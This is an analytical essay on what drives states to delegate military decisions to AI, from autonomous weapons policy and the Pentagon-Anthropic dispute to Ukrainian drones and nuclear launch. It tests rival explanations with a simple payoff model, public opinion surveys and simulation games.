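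This rule is looser than many people suppose. According to Scharre, official policy does not require humans to be "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack, though American officers often use the phrase. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official presenting it, told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt.

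*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* does not clearly define "appropriate" human judgement, as Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The term is vague because stopping a missile and bombing a house call for different amounts of human judgement, but the vagueness also makes it hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule. In 2021 NSCAI's commissioners judged that the Pentagon's procedures could ensure safe and lawful autonomous weapons, and found little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures.

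The directive is now under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. He also asked for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so an operator who could only interrupt an attack would meet that standard. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, raising concerns about a rapid rewrite and asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' use of human judgement.

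Some senators want to put firmer rules into law. According to Liang, a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of how they chose their targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The administration's budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's testing office by two-thirds, although the Senate bill would give that office more to check.

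### What the Pentagon has announced since January 2026

Hegseth set a much faster timetable in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), whose title uses the administration's secondary name for the Pentagon. He wrote on 9 January that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any internal rule that slowed adoption and was not required by law.

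The strategy has seven leading projects. One, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." That phrase could cover anything from drafting plans for an officer to directing an attack, and the public text does not specify who would approve a strike. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. A third gives commercial chatbots to the department's three million staff, most of whom will use them for ordinary office work. Hegseth asked for first demonstrations within six months, but a weapon needs much more work after a demonstration before it can enter service.

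The same caution applies to the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials aim for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise such a command. The Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

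### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic demanded assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions.

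On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026)). Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, later argued that operational control belonged to the president and Hegseth's department, "not a tech company." Anthropic argued in court that the government was excluding it for disagreeing.

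The courts have so far reached different conclusions because the government acted under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the record justifying the government's actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The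 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic's terms were stricter than the government's own policy, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wants to decide for itself how much to delegate to AI. It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon planned to let Claude choose whom to kill, because a military might demand every lawful use to avoid asking a supplier's permission during a war. Trump's June memorandum applied the same principle to other suppliers by requiring that no company be able to disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on.

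### What is known about China

There is less evidence about Chinese practice. In 2018 Chinese diplomats at a UN meeting supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. But they defined such weapons as ones that nobody could stop after activation and that could teach themselves abilities beyond what people expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would leave armies free to use almost anything they were likely to build.

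China certainly has some automated systems. Its warships carry rapid-fire guns similar to the Phalanx, and it bought Harpy drones from Israel in the 1990s. Claims about newer weapons are less certain. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the American defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were advertising drones capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes, but advertisements do not establish that the drones work or that the PLA uses them that way.

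AI Frontiers describes the PLA's plans for "intelligentized" warfare, which include AI to help commanders attack an enemy's kill chain, drone swarms to overwhelm defences, and a network that combines data from units on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids published by the PLA, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence of what the PLA wants to buy openly, but an army would probably keep a nuclear project out of public tenders.

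According to AI Frontiers, Chinese leaders want AI to help them direct operations from Beijing, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up important decisions. That is plausible, but the same wish for control could also lead them to automate. NSCAI's commissioners noted that leaders might automate a launch if they trusted machines to carry out orders more than they trusted people. Xi has purged the commanders of his land-based missile force, so he may well distrust some of his officers, but there is no public sign that he has responded by automating launches.

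In his June memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," but gives no examples. The Chinese and American records look fairly similar on public evidence. Both countries have automated defences against fast missiles and are developing swarms and AI that helps commanders. Unlike China, the United States has also used AI-assisted targeting in a major war.

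### Delegation under fire in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has been a harder test of delegation than any peacetime programme, because both armies try to jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. A remotely controlled drone that loses its link usually crashes or drifts off course. ARI considers jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a drone that can carry on alone may still complete its mission.

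Ukrainian developers responded by automating the end of the flight. A pilot flies the drone towards the front and selects a vehicle on the screen. Software then steers the drone to the target, even if jamming blocks the signal. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

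That improvement also reduces the need for pilots, whom Ukraine cannot easily replace. A crew needs an average of five to ten flights per hit at the lower success rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones. The same number of pilots could therefore hit roughly four to seven times as many targets, if they had enough drones and found enough targets. The percentages are field estimates, not results of a controlled test, and they probably vary a good deal with the weather, the target and the enemy's jamming.

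This is a limited delegation, because the pilot still chooses the target. The software then guides the drone to it, roughly as guided missiles have done for decades after a soldier locks on and fires. Scharre said that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but that they were mostly remotely controlled and did not work together in any real way. Letting a drone search for its own target after losing contact would be a much bigger step, because nobody could call it back if it chose an ambulance.

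Both armies also get around jamming without giving drones autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the pilot's commands, which radio jammers then cannot block. It limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps a person in control until impact.

### Nuclear launch as the exception

States have guarded the decision to launch nuclear weapons more closely than any other. NSCAI's commissioners urged the United States to pledge that only humans would make that decision, and they wanted Russia and China to do the same. They admitted that nobody could verify such pledges, but thought they could still help with what the commissioners called "a classic prisoner's dilemma", because a country that trusted its rivals not to build risky launch systems would have less reason to build one itself.

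The situation the commissioners described is closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it expects the same in return, so even an unverifiable promise can do some good. Trust would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a country does better by automating its launches even if it is certain that its rival will not. It is also unclear why one country's automatic launch system would make its rival want one. A government is more likely to want such a system because it fears that a surprise attack will kill its leaders before they can respond.

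That fear lay behind the best-known precedent for automation, the Soviet Perimeter system, which would pass on launch authority if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders could switch the system on in a crisis, and authority would go to a few officers in a deep bunker. The officers could then launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automated version, but on Hoffman's account they decided against it.

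Perimeter automated the judgement that the country was under attack and its leaders were probably dead, but left the last step to officers who would have had little information except what the machine gave them. Accounts of the system still conflict, but in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it existed and was on duty.

States have made only some of the promises that NSCAI wanted. In 2022 the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short, had no legal force and included no way to check compliance. Russia was not a party to it.

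AI Frontiers doubts that Biden and Xi gave up much, since neither would have considered letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This seems right, but a promise that requires little can still be useful if it corrects a rival's false belief. The 2025 US defence authorisation act also calls for a person in the loop. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang reports that the draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

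Much of what leads up to a launch decision therefore remains open to automation. NSCAI's commissioners thought AI should help with early warning, partly because software that compares several sensors could eliminate false alarms. Scharre agrees that AI could give leaders more time. A government usually has 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike, and AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around radar could reduce this to under ten minutes.

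Scharre uses the case of Stanislav Petrov to show how warning systems can fail. Petrov was a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. He knew new equipment often failed and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He put the odds that the attack was real at about even, but told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

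## Does belief in a race or the rivalry itself drive delegation?

A computer in Petrov's place could have reported an attack faster, but the extra speed would have gained the Soviet Union very little, because it could still have retaliated later with missiles that survived. A ship's crew with a missile a few seconds away cannot wait. Because human slowness hardly matters in some decisions, it cannot explain every case of delegation.

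### What each explanation predicts

If structural pressure drives delegation, we should expect armed forces to hand decisions to machines where keeping humans in control measurably makes them lose fights, whatever their leaders say about a race. We should also expect them to keep people in charge where an extra minute makes no difference.

If perceived pressure drives delegation, policy is likely to change soon after beliefs do, even if the weapons stay the same. Governments are also likely to delegate more than their tests support, because leaders who think they are losing a race will not want to wait for the results.

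Cost and convenience could drive delegation without a rival. Software that sorts drone footage would save analysts' time even if every other country gave up AI. If cost and convenience are the cause, delegation should start with tedious work, speed up when software becomes cheaper, and happen in hospitals and hotels as well as in armies.

These predictions often overlap. A drone that needs fewer pilots is cheaper and may also win more battles, and a real threat usually changes what leaders believe. The most useful cases are those where the predictions differ.

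### An illustration with two countries

Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to delegate a certain military decision to AI. The payoffs are invented. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both delegate, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and both risk machine errors. If only one delegates, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. On average:

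- Holding back is worth 4p.
- Delegating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2.

Holding back is better when p is above 2/3, so a country that puts p at 60 per cent will delegate and one that puts it at 70 per cent will not, even if they have the same weapons and face the same dangers.

| Change to the original numbers | Holding back pays if the rival's chance of holding back is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
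| A country that holds back alone gets 1 | 1/2 |
| Leaders believe that a country that holds back alone gets −6 | 8/9 |
| A country that delegates alone gets 5 | Never pays |

A secure nuclear arsenal might raise the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, because a rival with better drones still could not conquer the country. Leaders who expect national ruin if they fall behind might put that payoff at −6. If they are wrong and the real payoff is 0, leaders who are 80 per cent sure that their rival will hold back should do the same, but they will delegate.

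When a country that delegates alone gets 5, it does better than under mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and trust no longer helps. Raising the payoff for holding back alone to 1 makes no difference, since delegating still yields 1 more at every value of p. In this example, modest protection provided by nuclear weapons encourages restraint when the problem is mistrust, but not when delegating is better whatever the other country does.

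### Wartime and peacetime adoption

Automated air defence is the clearest case of structural pressure, partly because it came before the talk of an AI race. Navies had automatic guns by the 1980s because ships' crews needed faster defences. The earliest example of the race argument in Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) is from 2016, when Senator Ted Cruz warned against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia.

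Ukraine's drones fit the same explanation fairly well. Developers automated only the final approach, where jamming defeats even a skilled pilot, so they delegated roughly as much as the jamming required. But there is also an economic reason to delegate, since the software saves scarce pilots. Drones can also avoid jamming by using fibre-optic cables, so a battlefield problem that favours delegation may have another solution.

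Structural pressure explains American targeting in Iran less well. No public evidence suggests that the United States had been losing because its officers chose targets too slowly. Its commanders seem to have wanted more strikes than their staff could plan by hand, so convenience seems a better explanation. They could reply that faster strikes destroy enemy missiles before launch, which would give speed military value even against a much weaker opponent.

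Hegseth's January 2026 strategy fits better with the view that belief in a race drives delegation. He justified haste by describing a race and cited no battle that Americans had lost through caution. Meanwhile, the administration planned to spend less on testing weapons. But no army can measure in peacetime which fights it would lose, and an army that waited for proof that caution was dangerous might have to lose a war to get it. Even if Hegseth is right about the danger of delay, he may be wrong about how much testing to give up.

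American spending does not suggest panic either. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Paul Scharre, reports that AI takes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and that Scharre calls the rivalry an "adoption competition" instead of an arms race. The budget may understate how much AI matters, because software is cheaper than ships. Scharre expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed, and this is what we would expect if structural pressure drives delegation.

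### Nuclear launch and drones

Belief in an AI race cannot by itself explain why states have delegated so much more to drones than to nuclear launch systems, because a government that believes in a race does so when deciding about both.

Delay and error have different consequences for drones and nuclear launch. A drone that loses contact with its pilot usually fails, while a missile submarine that waits an hour for orders can still retaliate. A drone's mistake can kill innocent people, but a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the country that made it. Automating launch would also save almost no labour, because governments so rarely have to consider launching. So whether structural pressure or convenience drives delegation, we would expect a state with a secure arsenal to hold back from automating launch.

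Leaders who doubt that their arsenal or command system would survive an attack may be more willing to delegate, as the Soviet Union was when it built Perimeter. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such a state is really vulnerable to a surprise attack or its leaders only believe it is, because governments keep the evidence among their most closely guarded secrets.

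### Before and after DeepSeek

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model is a useful test because American beliefs changed much faster than the technology. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but public attention peaked only on 27 January, by which time the company's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American rankings. The model did not become more capable during that week.

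Before then, Washington had thought the United States was far ahead in large language models, the political scientist Amy Zegart recalls in the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough DeepSeek vs American Dominance*. Williams writes in *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025) that narratives of American leadership in AI "collapsed" that month.

Politicians reacted quickly to the release, which Trump called "a wake-up call." By 11 February, Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and restrict joint research, and both parties' leaders on the House committee on China were pressing for tighter controls, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025).

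But the main policies were already underway before the public reacted to DeepSeek. Biden had introduced the chip controls and tightened them just before leaving office (Fortune, 2025). Trump's executive order on AI, which led to his action plan, also came before the reaction (Mintz, *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty*, 2025). Senator Mike Rounds told reporters that the country was still "on the right track" (Bloomberg Government, *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*).

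These early American responses concerned chips, trade and research, and none of them transferred a decision from a soldier to a machine. They are good evidence that a change of belief can alter how politicians want to compete, but we can learn little from them about delegation. People who believe in a race can also favor very different policies. A year later, Roll Call found members of Congress citing the race to argue for more coal, faster building permits and stricter chip controls.

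China provides a better test of how beliefs affect domestic AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing loosens its rules when it feels behind and tightens them when it feels strong. Beijing softened its generative AI rules in the year after ChatGPT appeared, which fits this cycle. But the economy was also weak, with growth down to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and youth unemployment at 21.3 per cent in June 2023, so Beijing had a reason to help companies even if it did not fear the United States.

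DeepSeek's R1 model made it possible to tell these two causes apart, because it restored Beijing's confidence while the economy stayed weak. Some controls returned, which fits the cycle. Officials reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's investors, and some of the company's employees surrendered their passports.

Yet China's use of AI sped up. Doctors consulted DeepSeek about treatment plans, and officials used it to look for missing people. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to start projects. If fear of falling behind were the main cause of delegation, adoption should have slowed as that fear eased. The Carnegie Endowment points instead to open models, which could let a province build its own tools at a fraction of the usual cost, and to local officials' wish to attract investment and look competent. These officials were competing with other provinces more than with the United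 States. National leaders may also have wanted to extend their new success, so foreign rivalry had not disappeared.

The Chinese military's procurement requests show a similar mixture. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found that in 2023 and 2024 the military was already requesting AI to support commanders' decisions. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement requests for DeepSeek-based tools over six months in 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. The military seems to have kept its earlier aims and adopted a convenient new model to pursue them. The requests indicate only interest and do not establish that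 the systems worked or entered service.

### How threats change public support

Surveys can measure the effect of a belief more directly than history can. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* describes a Gallup poll in which 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48 per cent were opposed. When the pollsters asked what respondents would think if other countries developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that American defence officials describe the competition in much the same way.

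Experiments give stronger evidence, because researchers can vary what people read and compare the results. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. Fear probably doesn't explain the effect of allies. People may find a weapon more acceptable, or assume it works, once other countries want it.

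Support for autonomous weapons also depends on how useful they seem. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2015 American experiment in which 61 per cent of participants supported the weapons when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. Only 41 per cent supported them when they were described as offensive and no more effective.

The enemy's identity may matter less. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The researchers did not vary whether the enemy had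 autonomous weapons, so this does not contradict the American results.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. Hawkish people were also more supportive. The strongest predictor of support was believing that AI is generally beneficial, which fits the idea that people accept military AI partly because they find AI useful elsewhere. These are correlations, so they do not show what caused people's opinions.

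Voters do not decide how a missile battery works, and generals may never consult them, so the surveys mainly show that a government that wants to delegate could win more public support by emphasising what its rivals are doing. That support would still be limited, because fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use of AI in all nine countries.

### The Intelligence Rising games

Simulation games let researchers watch people make decisions under competition instead of asking for their opinions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players typically form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses two policy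 actions and decides how to use its researchers without knowing what the others will do. Teams can keep their choices secret. They try to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll usually decides whether the finished system is safe.

In games where all the research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together in only a few games, and even then at least one powerful team usually cheated. The facilitators offered teams a chance to delay deployment for safety in almost every game, and no team took it because of imminent danger. Outcomes were often better when players paused earlier, before their AI reached human level.

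The games say less about military delegation. In several, the American government wanted autonomous weapons, and technology companies agreed to build them in return for resources or favourable policies. The companies agreed because the terms were good, a motive that doesn't require any belief about China.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the exercise's limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote up their own impressions. They had completed reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe or North America, and many worked on AI or were training to do so. Players had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave, and their guesses may have come from the race narrative that the game might otherwise have tested.

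The rules also rewarded teams for winning, so the designers had built some of the structural pressure into the game. The results suggest that people who understand the dangers of AI may still race when rewarded for winning, but cannot show that real governments face such rewards. A useful follow-up would isolate the effect of belief by keeping the rules the same and telling some teams that their rival was racing and others that it was holding back.

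### How a belief becomes a real pressure

A mistaken belief in a danger can create that danger. In the invented example, suppose one country's leaders wrongly think that holding back alone would give them −6, when it would really give them 0. They are 80 per cent sure that their rival will hold back, but they now need to be at least 8/9 sure, so they delegate. The rival preferred mutual restraint, but it now gets 0 by holding back and 2 by delegating, so it delegates too.

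Later, the first country's leaders discover that they had been wrong to think they had to delegate. The discovery comes too late to help them, because the rival's response has since made delegation necessary. Holding back would now bring them 0, and delegating brings 2.

An outsider who saw only the final result, two countries that both lose by stopping, could easily conclude that the rivalry had forced them to delegate from the start. To learn otherwise, a historian would need to know which country delegated first and what its leaders believed at the time. Even that might not settle the question, because leaders often act on warnings that are partly true.

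Knowing what a country would do if it were certain that its rival had stopped delegating to AI would help show why it delegates. A country that had delegated only out of mistrust would stop too. A warship's crew would keep its automatic gun, because an incoming missile is just as fast when a person fires it, and an office that uses AI to save money would also carry on. The test is complicated by the fact that an army that had delegated out of mistrust might continue because it had dismissed its analysts and would find it expensive to bring them back.

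### What talks and inspections could change

If the pressure comes mainly from mistrust, talks could make a large difference. In the original example, even a statement nobody could verify would change both sides' decisions if it raised each side's confidence in the other from 60 to 70 per cent.

Governments could also try to reduce the fear of what happens to the loser. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that agreements protecting every state's autonomy after very advanced AI arrives would be essential. In the example, a credible promise of this kind would raise leaders' estimate of holding back alone from −6 towards 0 or 1. The facilitators doubted that making such a promise credible would be easy, because the winner might be strong enough to break it. Sharing safety methods would be a smaller step. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information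 about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because each superpower benefited if the other's arsenal was under control.

If a country does better by delegating even when its rival holds back, reassurance is not enough, and an agreement has to make cheating less attractive. For example, if inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a country that delegates alone, and being caught lowers its payoff by 4, its expected payoff falls from 5 to 3. Holding back then becomes worthwhile again for a country that trusts its rival enough.

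Inspectors would struggle to do this for military AI. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which an army could change after inspectors left. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept enough monitoring to enforce limits on superintelligence. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so counting advanced chips might not work forever. In the Intelligence Rising games, teams could secretly build up cyber power, which seemed to cause more instability than conventional forces that everyone could see.

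Even without a treaty, armies can sometimes reduce the structural pressure to delegate by making human control work better, as fibre-optic cables do for drones. According to Rodriguez, Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely and puts more hope in "circuit breakers" that could halt automated systems before an incident escalates.

Where delegation is mainly a matter of cost and convenience, talks with a rival would achieve little, because neither side is responding to the other. Each government could instead require better tests and give officers more time to check the software's recommendations, without its rival's permission. But officials may cite the race as a reason to do neither.

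Public opinion still leaves room for agreements. The American experiment in *AI on the Battlefield?* found that competition from other countries made people more willing to build lethal AI weapons but did not change their support for global cooperation to limit them.
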